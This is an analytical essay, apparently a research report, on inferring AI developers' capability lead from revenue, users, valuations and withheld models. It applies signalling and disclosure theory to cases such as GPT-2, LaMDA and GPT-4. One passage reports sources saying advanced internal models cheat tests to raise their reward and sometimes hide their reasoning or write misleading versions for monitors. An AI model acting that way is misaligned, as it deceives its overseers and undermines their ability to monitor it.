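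### Where $50 billion and $70 billion came from

Two newsletters published very different run rates for OpenAI. Parekh wrote on 26 November that the company was heading for about $70 billion. On 4 December, Sharp (2026) wrote in *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI* that it had stalled at $50 billion. Both numbers come from what OpenAI told investors about September.

OpenAI indicated at an investor event that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, and several news organisations reported this. On 8 October the Financial Times revealed that documents for OpenAI's backers showed a figure close to $50 billion (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*). Sources told Mills that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis.

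The quarterly accounts support that explanation. OpenAI's revenue averaged $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter and totalled $10 billion in the third. A run rate of $50 billion means $4.2 billion in September, which leaves a plausible $2.9 billion each for July and August. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September, which leaves only $2.1 billion for each of the two earlier months. Revenue would have had to dip and then almost triple, so the $70 billion must include sales that OpenAI leaves out of its quarterly revenue.

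The $20 billion gap is also too large to be a commission like Anthropic's. At a 16% commission, a gap that size would require $125 billion a year of partner sales, so OpenAI must either receive a much smaller share of some partner sales or leave some out. Mills describes OpenAI as recording its share, but Reuters reported that OpenAI excludes sales through clouds such as Amazon's and Google's.

Sharp's claim that revenue has stalled is doubtful. The $50 billion figure is for September, and a chart that repeated it for October and November would look flat even if sales had changed. Sharp credits the chart to ChatGPT and names no source for the later months.

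OpenAI's $50 billion is also a net figure, while Anthropic's $81 billion is gross. Parekh compares gross figures, $70 billion and $81 billion, but OpenAI's is a month older. If OpenAI kept growing in October at its third-quarter pace, about 14% a month, its gross run rate would have reached $80 billion. Anthropic clearly earned more in the third quarter, but its lead in current sales may be small. OpenAI hasn't explained its restatement in enough detail for outsiders to tell.

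### A tenfold gap in revenue

China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Chinese firms' income comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, and licence fees. They also benefit indirectly when AI helps sell cloud services and advertising.

Chinese companies are much closer to the leaders in model capability than in revenue. On Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier. A tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue would be $2.7 billion, and the two companies were already earning nearly twice that a year before, so the Chinese firms are more than a year behind by revenue. One reason is that several of them publish their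 models' weights, which people can use without paying, and this lowers their place in a ranking by revenue.

### Users, tokens and market shares

User numbers depend on how often somebody must use a product to be counted. In October 2025 OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google announced 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. A monthly total includes people who open an app only once a month, most of whom a weekly total leaves out, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the 150 million difference between the two figures. Both figures are now over a year old, and each company compiled its own.

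The number of paying users is a better measure of how much people value a product. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, draws on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. It reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and that consumers and businesses each supply about half of its revenue. Free ChatGPT users bring in little so far. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that the company's advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion in August, about 2% of its total.

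The company with the most users may not have the most revenue. In June, Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude had a solid base among businesses but was "not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI that quarter.

Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, measures the amount of use rather than the number of users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2025 that the company was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Customers who connected their own software directly to Google's models accounted for 7 billion a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, less than a quarter of the total. Google's own products generated much of the rest, including search-page summaries that nobody had specifically requested. Token counts also favour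 wordy models such as Fable 5.2, because a model that uses four times as many tokens for the same job raises its developer's count without serving more customers.

Estimates of business spending come from firms with their own connections to developers. Pejic reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on access to models through programming interfaces, close to double its rival's share. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Ramp, a corporate card company, counts how many of its customers pay each developer, and its backers include Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI. These connections don't prove that either firm's numbers are wrong, and Anthropic's filing confirms that its business sales are very large. Neither method captures the AI that Google bundles with its other services, which is a more serious problem.

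Government contracts are even weaker evidence, because politics can decide them. In February 2026 the US Department of War moved to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Anthropic lost a large customer to its main rival that week, even though neither company's models had become better or worse.

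### Do customers pay for the best model?

The argument that revenue and user numbers measure leadership is strongest when the customers are businesses. Many businesses can test several models on their own work and measure the results, and they can switch easily. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks told Axios they wanted to offer employees several models. Even Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded its cloud customers' access to OpenAI's models in spring 2026. A developer whose models fall behind should therefore soon lose sales.

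Anthropic's filing gives some support to this view. The company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Customers rarely increase their spending that much on a product that disappoints them. But the increase reflects the type of product as well as its quality. Anthropic charges many customers by usage, and its agents use far more computing power than a chatbot. A company that moves from chat to agents can therefore spend several times as much, even if a rival's agents are just as good.

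Price cuts make revenue even harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. All three happened together, so the revenue figures can't show how much of the growth came from better models. A price cut can also reduce revenue while attracting users, which would make a developer look weaker by revenue but stronger by number of users.

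Google's distribution can win it customers even when its models are behind. Its models fell well behind in the summer of 2026, but it could still put Gemini in front of people who had never compared it with other models, through its search engine, office software and Android phones. Habit then helps to keep those people using it. If Google's user numbers rose during those months, the rise would have been poor evidence that its models were catching up.

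Even a single purchase can have several causes. Sharp now uses Google's Gemini 4 Neon for most research and calls it the best model he has tried. He bought it through a Black Friday offer of $2.99 a month for three months, which included a YouTube subscription, and describes the decision as easy. Google gained a paying user, but it is unclear from the sale whether the model, the price or the YouTube subscription mattered most.

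Apple's choice of a supplier for Siri, its voice assistant, raises the same problem on a far larger scale. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple had judged Anthropic's models better than Google's as a basis for a new Siri, but favoured Google for financial reasons, partly because the two companies already had a search agreement. When Apple and Google announced their deal in January 2026, they said Apple had found Google's technology to be the most capable foundation. If Bloomberg was right, one of the industry's most valuable customers chose the model it considered weaker, and outsiders who believed the announcement would have concluded that Google was ahead of Anthropic when Apple had found the reverse.

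Changes in spending by businesses that can switch freely are the most useful market evidence, and much more informative than total revenue or total users. If a developer gains these customers at stable prices, for work they can check, it probably has a better model for that work.

### What valuations add

A valuation is a forecast of profits, so it depends on future costs and competition as well as on present models. Investors can therefore agree on whose model is best and still value its developer differently. They also weigh factors that have little to do with models. Before the flotation, for example, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic partly on its governance, including whether its founders would keep control.

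Valuations also share the weaknesses of the revenue figures. OpenAI's last private valuation, $1.25 trillion, is 25 times a run rate of $50 billion but 18 times one of $70 billion. Anthropic's IPO price values it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, or about 17 times its run rate. So OpenAI looks much more expensive than Anthropic under one accounting method and about equally expensive under the other. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that AI shares fell when the lower figure came out in October. They fell even though the restatement hadn't changed what any customer was paying OpenAI.

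Investors also have motives other than the quality of a developer's models. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD were among a group that agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's flotation. Google, Nvidia and AMD also supply the company's computing systems, which gave them another reason to support it. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so Google profits when this rival does well.

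Share prices react to news about capability, but also to other things. Pejic attributes the rise in Anthropic's shares by 1 December to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards and to the company's addition to a major share index. The news is relevant to capability, but funds that track the index have to buy the shares regardless of how good Claude is.

### Models that earn nothing

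A model that its developer uses only internally brings in no sales, and one with limited access earns money from only a few customers. Either can still raise revenue later, because staff can use a strong internal model to improve the public ones or train a smaller model on its outputs (distillation). Customers then pay for the improved public model, and the accounts don't separate out the internal model's contribution.

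Until then, revenue and user numbers can even be higher for the developer with the weaker internal model. A developer short of chips may turn away paying customers so it can run a withheld model for its own research, and a rival whose internal model is weaker may take those sales.

The delay affects released models as well. Anthropic's latest quarterly accounts end on 30 September, almost six weeks before it released Fable 5.2. They therefore include no sales of Fable 5.2, which set the capability record in November, and they don't reflect any models the company had trained but not released.

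## What can be inferred when a developer withholds its best model?

An unreleased model leaves little trace in a developer's accounts, so observers try to draw conclusions from the decision to withhold it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers at the top of the public rankings in late 2026, each have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. But developers withhold models for at least eight reasons, some of which can apply even when the model isn't strong.

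| Reason for withholding | What it implies about capability | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | High in at least one dangerous field, not necessarily overall | Test results in that field, and access for vetted partners |
| Weak safeguards | Too high for the safeguards the developer has now | Release once the safeguards improve |
| Too little compute to serve it | Nothing directly, though large models cost more to run | High prices, tight usage limits, and release when new chips arrive |
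| Protection against distillation | High enough for rivals to want a copy | Smaller public models trained on its outputs |
| Use in the developer's own research | High in coding and AI research | Heavy internal use and faster progress |
| Government review | Perhaps above some threshold | A named agency and, eventually, a decision |
| Publicity | Nothing, unless outsiders can check the claims | A loud announcement with few checkable results |
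| A disappointing model | Lower than the developer hoped | Silence, postponements or a cancelled launch |

A developer may have several reasons for withholding a model and will probably announce the most flattering one. Asking whether the developer would have acted the same way with a weak model is therefore more useful than looking for a single true reason.

### Dangerous models and weak safeguards

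A developer may withhold a model because it fears that customers would misuse it. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites TIME's reporting that leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models over risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. If the danger is real, it is good evidence that the model is capable in that field, but weaker evidence that the developer leads overall.

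A developer may also withhold a model because its safeguards are too weak. According to Mills' sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. One cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests and so also rewards cheating that raises its score. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

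Whether a developer withholds a model for safety depends on the gap between the model's capability and the developer's ability to control it. If two developers have equally capable models and the one with poor safeguards withholds its model, observers may wrongly conclude that this developer is ahead. A developer can instead strengthen the safeguards and release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

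Withholding a model also does more to prevent misuse by customers than to prevent harm from the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a developer says it can't control a model but lets its own staff use it widely, it probably has other reasons for keeping the model from customers, although it can monitor staff more closely than customers.

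Mills' sources are anonymous, and rumours of frighteningly powerful models can raise a company's value. But some of the sources also accused executives of putting profit before safety, which a company is unlikely to spread as advertising. There is also public evidence, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can check the proof without using the model.

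### Strong models that cost too much to sell

A developer that withholds its best model may look weak when it is actually short of computing power. Suppose it can serve 100 million answers a day with its current model, and its new model needs five times as much computing power per answer. If it moved all its capacity to the new model, it could serve only 20 million. Unless customers would pay five times as much per answer, the switch would reduce its revenue.

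A developer that is short of chips must still have had enough to train its new model. Training happens once, whereas serving takes more chips as use grows, so the developer may have the best model in existence and be unable to offer it widely. The shortage isn't evidence that the model is strong, because a large model can need many chips to serve and still be mediocre.

Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model generated 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At Claude Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million tokens, that run would cost about $3,900. A $200 monthly subscription allows at most about $2,500 worth of use, so one such run would exceed the month's allowance.

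A developer that is short of chips can still release its best model by charging more or limiting use, so a shortage explains a small, expensive release better than no release at all. A developer that sells no access must usually have a more valuable use for the chips, most likely its own research.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on whether developers would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

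Interviewees most often expected developers to withhold models to protect their competitive advantage (12 interviews). Limited computing power came up as a reason in ten. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that automating scarce expertise gives a company an advantage too valuable to give up.

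Six interviewees also mentioned the risk that capabilities would spread to others, for example through distillation. One expected developers to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The public model's capability would then be a rough minimum for the hidden model's, because a smaller model trained on another's outputs is usually less capable overall.

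Financial pressure discourages developers from withholding models. It came up in ten interviews, and a start-up founder argued that people overestimate the chances of secrecy because AI companies have to show investors growing revenue. The sample is small and partly self-selected, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some other participants through recommendations. So the interviews are better evidence of why a developer might withhold a model than of how often developers do.

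### Reviews, publicity and failures

A delay for government review reveals little about how capable a model is, because its length depends largely on the agency and on what it finds. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how British and American government testers found weaknesses in non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and how the companies used those findings to improve the safeguards. A long review could therefore reflect a very capable model or safeguards that are easy to bypass.

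People often explain withholding a model as a bid for publicity, because announcing a dangerous model attracts attention. Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic describes the company's safety narrative as part of a strategy that reinforces its market position. That may be right, but a company can also profit from a true warning. And publicity can't explain why a developer would withhold a model it never mentions. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as a gimmick or out of real worry, but leans towards worry.

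Some models turn out to be disappointing. Shortly before Llama 4 came out and disappointed users, The Information reported that Meta had delayed it after running into problems. Google cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026. A developer with a disappointing model has an obvious motive to say nothing, or to let people believe one of the other explanations for withholding it.

### When a costly act is believable

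Romero argues that a company that leaves "a ton of money on the table" must have a good reason. This is an informal version of an economic theory. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. He answered that an expensive qualification can separate the two groups, but only if it costs good workers less than poor ones.

In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, but costs the more productive workers only 0.5 because they find studying easier. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which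 is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so employers can trust the qualification even if studying teaches nothing useful.

Withholding a model costs a developer more when the model is strong, because a strong model would earn more than a weak one. Suppose that withholding a model for three months would persuade investors that it was strong, and that their confidence was worth $1 billion to the developer. If a strong model would have earned $3 billion in those months and a weak one $0.2 billion, a developer with a weak model would gain $0.8 billion by withholding it, while a developer with a strong one would lose $2 billion. Investors who understood this wouldn't treat withholding as a sign of strength.

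Romero's argument therefore works only if outsiders already have good evidence that the model is valuable. They can't use the revenue the developer forgoes by withholding it as that evidence, because the amount depends on how good the model is.

Publishing results that others can check fits Spence's condition much better, because a developer with a strong model can do it easily, while one with a weak model may be unable to do it at all. Giving independent partners access has a similar effect if they are free to report what they find.

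### What Anthropic's delay of Claude signalled

Spence also notes that how hard a signal is to send can depend on one quality of the sender but not another. Withholding a model can therefore be evidence of a developer's caution even if it isn't evidence of capability, because a developer that cares a lot about preventing harm is more willing to give up revenue for that purpose than one that cares only about money.

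*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies the idea of costly signals to AI and distinguishes four kinds. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it breaks its word. A developer can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities. It can accept instalment costs, which it will keep incurring in the future. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it may recover over time, such as the cost of research into more interpretable models.

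CSET's example of instalment costs was Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. By CSET's account, Anthropic gave up potential revenue to avoid encouraging the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. The delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. CSET interpreted it as a signal of restraint, not of a capability lead. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on the board of OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, at the time, so she was not praising her own company.

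The strength of such a signal depends on how much the developer gave up. If Anthropic had lacked the chips to serve a popular chatbot, it would have lost less by waiting. A developer also loses much less from a week's delay than from a year's. Using the withheld model to improve its next product makes up for some of the lost sales, which weakens the signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional, so observers may mistake a delay with a purely practical cause for a deliberate message.

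Past restraint is also only partial evidence of future restraint. Anthropic dropped its unilateral safety commitment in February 2026, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The decision may have hurt the company's reputation, but its revenue kept growing fast. A commitment is a weak signal of what a company will do next if dropping it does so little harm to the business.

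### Why silence can be bad news

Some developers publish results for a model they withhold. Anthropic did this with a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, which the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* calls an unusual step. Others say nothing about the models they withhold, and the theory of disclosure explains how to interpret their silence.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. The salesman can conceal facts but can't misreport them, because the buyer can verify any claim. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument the same year.

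Suppose a new AI model scores between 0 and 100 on a checkable test, with every score equally likely. Investors value its developer according to the score they expect.

1. If investors assumed that silent developers were average, they would expect a score of 50 from them.
2. Every developer with a score above 50 would then publish it to get a higher valuation.
3. Only scores from 0 to 50 would remain hidden, so investors would lower their estimate for silent developers to 25.
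4. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would now publish too, and the estimate would fall again.

The process continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Milgrom uses the term "extreme skepticism" for a buyer's assumption that anything the salesman conceals is as bad as it could be. Faced with such a buyer, the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

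Milgrom also covers the case where the buyer has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. This rule is useful for reading launch announcements. If a developer publishes five comparable scores for a withheld model and the lowest is 70, a sceptical reader should assume that the unpublished scores are 70 or less.

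The full argument works only if the salesman loses nothing by disclosing and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Neither condition holds well for withheld AI models.

### When a strong developer stays silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some firms stay silent when disclosure itself harms them. In the example above, suppose that publishing a score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, perhaps because it helps rivals. Developers with scores below 20 now stay silent, and investors expect a score of 10 from them. A developer with exactly 20 is indifferent, because publishing would also leave it with 10. If the harm rises to 30 points, every developer below 60 stays silent, so silence is still bad news on average but no longer means that the model is terrible.

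Disclosing information about internal models can harm frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues list several risks, including revealing a new training run well before release, showing how a company divides its computing power, and prompting rivals to speed up their research. A developer that admits how much freedom it gives its internal models may also attract regulators' attention. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that it takes the first kind of risk seriously.

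In Verrecchia's model, every company has the same disclosure cost, but the developer with the best model may lose the most by disclosing. Suppose the cost is 10 points for most developers but 70 for those scoring above 90, because their methods are the most worth copying. Developers scoring below about 46 or above 90 would then stay silent. Investors would expect a silent developer to score about 36, even though some silent developers would have the best models.

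Disclosure costs can also fall. Christina Zhu notes in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that the threshold for disclosure falls with its cost, which may explain why companies report some news late. A developer might likewise publish an old model's results once rivals have caught up and have nothing left to copy. Charnock and colleagues propose high-level summaries, short delays and confidential reports to regulators to reduce the cost of disclosure. If public summaries became low-cost and routine, a developer's refusal to provide one would be a stronger sign of bad news than it is today.

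In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One of Dye's two explanations is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has anything to disclose. Similarly, an AI developer may be silent because its new model did badly or because it hasn't finished testing the model.

In the example without disclosure costs, if there were a 50% chance that the developer had no score yet, investors would expect a silent developer's score to be about 41. Any developer with a lower score could then stay silent and be mistaken for one that was still testing. If investors became 90% sure that a score existed, their estimate would fall to about 24. Silence should therefore be weak evidence of a low score soon after a developer finishes training a model, and stronger evidence as months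 pass without results.

The inference also depends on the developer's reputation. *False Modesty*, an economics paper, finds that a sender whom people already expect to be good may withhold good news, because mediocre senders are the most eager to announce it. *Silence is Safest*, by Bond and Zeng, cites evidence that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't display them, while those with the next-best ratings display theirs to stand out. OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly keep quiet about a good result that a lesser-known developer would advertise.

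A developer may also stay silent because it is uncertain what its audience wants to hear, a reason Bond and Zeng give in the title of their paper. Investors might welcome news that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, while regulators might try to restrict the model. A developer that can't predict which reaction will dominate may prefer to say nothing, however capable its model is.

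### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines these considerations. The probability of an explanation, given what the developer did, is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that it would lead the developer to act that way, divided by the sum of these products for all the possible explanations.

Suppose outsiders know that a developer has trained a new model, and they consider three possibilities. The model may be strong and dangerous, strong but too expensive to serve, or disappointing. The probabilities in the first, second and fourth columns of figures below are invented.

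| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of withholding and publishing checkable results | Probability afterwards | Chance of withholding in silence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and dangerous | 0.30 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.20 | 15% |
| Strong but short of compute | 0.30 | 0.40 | 43% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Disappointing | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.60 | 62% |

If the developer publishes results, the three products are 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008. They add up to 0.278, and 0.15 divided by 0.278 is 54%. The probability that the model is strong, for either reason, rises from 60% to 97%. If the developer stays silent, it falls to 38%.

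Someone who knew only that the developer had withheld the model, and not whether it had published results, would put the probability of a strong model at 63%, barely higher than their initial 60%. In this example, almost all the information comes from what the developer publishes rather than from its decision to withhold.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.02, the chance that a developer with a disappointing model would withhold it and still publish impressive, checkable results. If outsiders can't check the results, a weak developer could more easily make its model look good. Raising the 0.02 to 0.20 lowers the probability that the model is strong from 97% to 77%.

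Silence is also weaker evidence of a disappointing model when disclosure would harm even a strong developer. If each kind of strong developer had a 50% chance of silently withholding its model, the probability that a silent developer's model is disappointing would be 44% instead of 62%. Someone who thinks frontier developers have a lot to hide from rivals should read less into their silence.

Published results do little to show whether a developer is withholding its best model because the model is dangerous or because the developer is short of compute. The two explanations start out equally likely, and the results move them only to 54% and 43%. The developer's later behaviour is more informative. A release soon after it acquires more chips suggests that a shortage of compute was the obstacle, while a release that follows new safeguards suggests that danger was.

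A developer can have a strong model without leading in capability. If Anthropic and OpenAI each withhold a model and publish impressive results, an observer could reasonably be 97% sure that each model is strong and still have no idea which is stronger.

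## What became of models that were held back before 2026?

Seven cases from before 2026 offer some evidence of how often a withheld model turns out to be good, which invented probabilities cannot show. Five of the models proved strong for their time, one fell short of its developer's hopes, and the quality of the seventh is still disputed.

### GPT-2: the first model withheld as dangerous

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation or spam. It also published GPT-2's scores, which set records on most of the standard language tests OpenAI tried, though people still did better on every test for which OpenAI gave a human score.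 GPT-2 got 63% right on a test of predicting missing words, compared with 59% for the previous record and over 95% for people. On a test based on children's books, it got 93%, compared with 96% for people.

Outsiders could try the small version, but for the full model they had only OpenAI's paper and samples OpenAI had chosen. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that a few journalists had been able to use the full model but academic researchers had not, which made it hard to say how advanced it was. Some researchers thought OpenAI was being sensibly cautious and others called withholding the model a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

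By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, released their own version. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported that the model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most datasets.

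OpenAI had meanwhile switched to a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how it published versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million weights in February, May and August, and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse and gave research partners access to the larger versions. It found people discussing misuse, but saw little sign that they had the skills to carry it out. Much of the discussion followed press coverage of OpenAI's warning.

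The partners' results also made releasing the full model look less risky. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. The full model was barely more convincing than a version anyone could already download. But the delay hadn't produced a good defence against misuse. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector of machine-written text might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and in November it reported about 95% for its own. It released the full model anyway because the misuse it feared hadn't appeared.

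Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and later a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the decision to withhold GPT-2 five years on in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. He also suspects that withholding the model led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The secrecy could not have lasted, since by Clark's rough estimate a model that cost $100,000 to train in 2019 cost $500 in 2024.

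OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was unusually capable but wrong about how soon it would be dangerous. People who dismissed the announcement as marketing were also wrong if they concluded that the model was ordinary.

### LaMDA and the cost of waiting

Google's chatbot began as a side project called Meena. The team wanted to give outsiders at least limited access, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but executives refused on the grounds that the chatbot fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness. The team gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. This account comes from *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fox Business republished in 2023.

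Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations, in which the model spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google's *LaMDA* listed bias, hateful speech and misleading information as risks the company wanted to minimise. Current and former employees told the Journal that Google also held the model back because executives feared for its reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. The two reasons are compatible, since a chatbot that invents facts is a bigger problem for a company whose business depends on trustworthy answers.

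Outsiders had little basis for judging whether LaMDA was better than OpenAI's models. The loudest public argument about it, in June 2022, didn't help, because it concerned an engineer's claim that LaMDA was sentient, which Google rejected. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts the dispute. In August Google let users try LaMDA, but only in structured scenarios.

The most informative evidence of the model's quality came from Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who led the work on it and had pushed for a public demonstration. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found a chatbot company, Character. They probably wouldn't have given up senior jobs at Google to rebuild a product they thought was poor.

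OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About a week later, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company was losing its advantage. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a start-up. Yet by 21 March 2023 Google was opening its chatbot Bard to the public, and Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023).

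Most users who compared Bard with OpenAI's products preferred OpenAI's. But Bard ran on what Pichai called a "lightweight and efficient version" of LaMDA, according to The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*, and people were comparing it with GPT-4, which was a week old. Their preference therefore doesn't show that LaMDA had been weak all along. Google also had PaLM, with 540 billion weights to LaMDA's 137 billion. It had revealed PaLM in April 2022 and was only now opening it to outside developers. "We clearly have more capable models," Pichai said in AI Business' *Google to Boost Capabilities of its Bard Chatbot*.

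The Journal describes the technology as more powerful than anything available when De Freitas and Shazeer first pushed for its release. If so, Google had a capability lead in chatbots and lost it without turning it into a product. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, that Google had been "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that it had also invested too little in scaling up its models. Caution explains why Google didn't release LaMDA, and underinvestment helps to explain why it had nothing better ready when it changed its mind. The damage wasn't permanent. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, weeks after analysts had praised Google's Gemini 3.

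### Two models the public didn't know about

When ChatGPT appeared, at least two stronger or comparable models already existed, and their developers had announced neither.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude about a year later, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company explained the decision only in March 2023, in an essay on its views about safety. Outsiders drew no conclusions from the decision in 2022 because hardly any of them knew about it.

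Votes on Chatbot Arena give some idea of how good Claude was. In May 2023, GPT-4 had a rating of 1274, Claude had 1224 and the model behind ChatGPT's free version had 1155. On those figures, Claude's answer would beat free ChatGPT's about 60% of the time and GPT-4's about 43%. Anthropic had improved Claude since 2022, so the original may have been weaker. Still, the company was evidently not hiding a failure, and CSET's 2023 reading of the delay as restraint holds up well.

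GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release on 14 March 2023. In between, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI already had a much better model in the winter when ChatGPT seemed to mark the frontier. GPT-4 later scored 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI said little about GPT-4 before its launch, and rumours spread, including one that the model had 100 trillion weights. In January 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people who believed the rumours would be disappointed. The company later said it had spent the months before launch on testing and safety work, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Some outsiders had privately seen good evidence of the model's abilities. Bill Gates watched it answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions correctly in September 2022, but published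 this only after the launch. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also been running on GPT-4 since February 2023, but Microsoft didn't confirm this until March.

Disclosure theory treats silence as a bad sign on average. Applying that rule to OpenAI in December 2022 would have led to the wrong conclusion, as would believing the rumours.

### Two large models that never came out

In June 2024 Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its new family, later that year. By late October the company had removed the model from its list of upcoming releases, and it never published results for the model.

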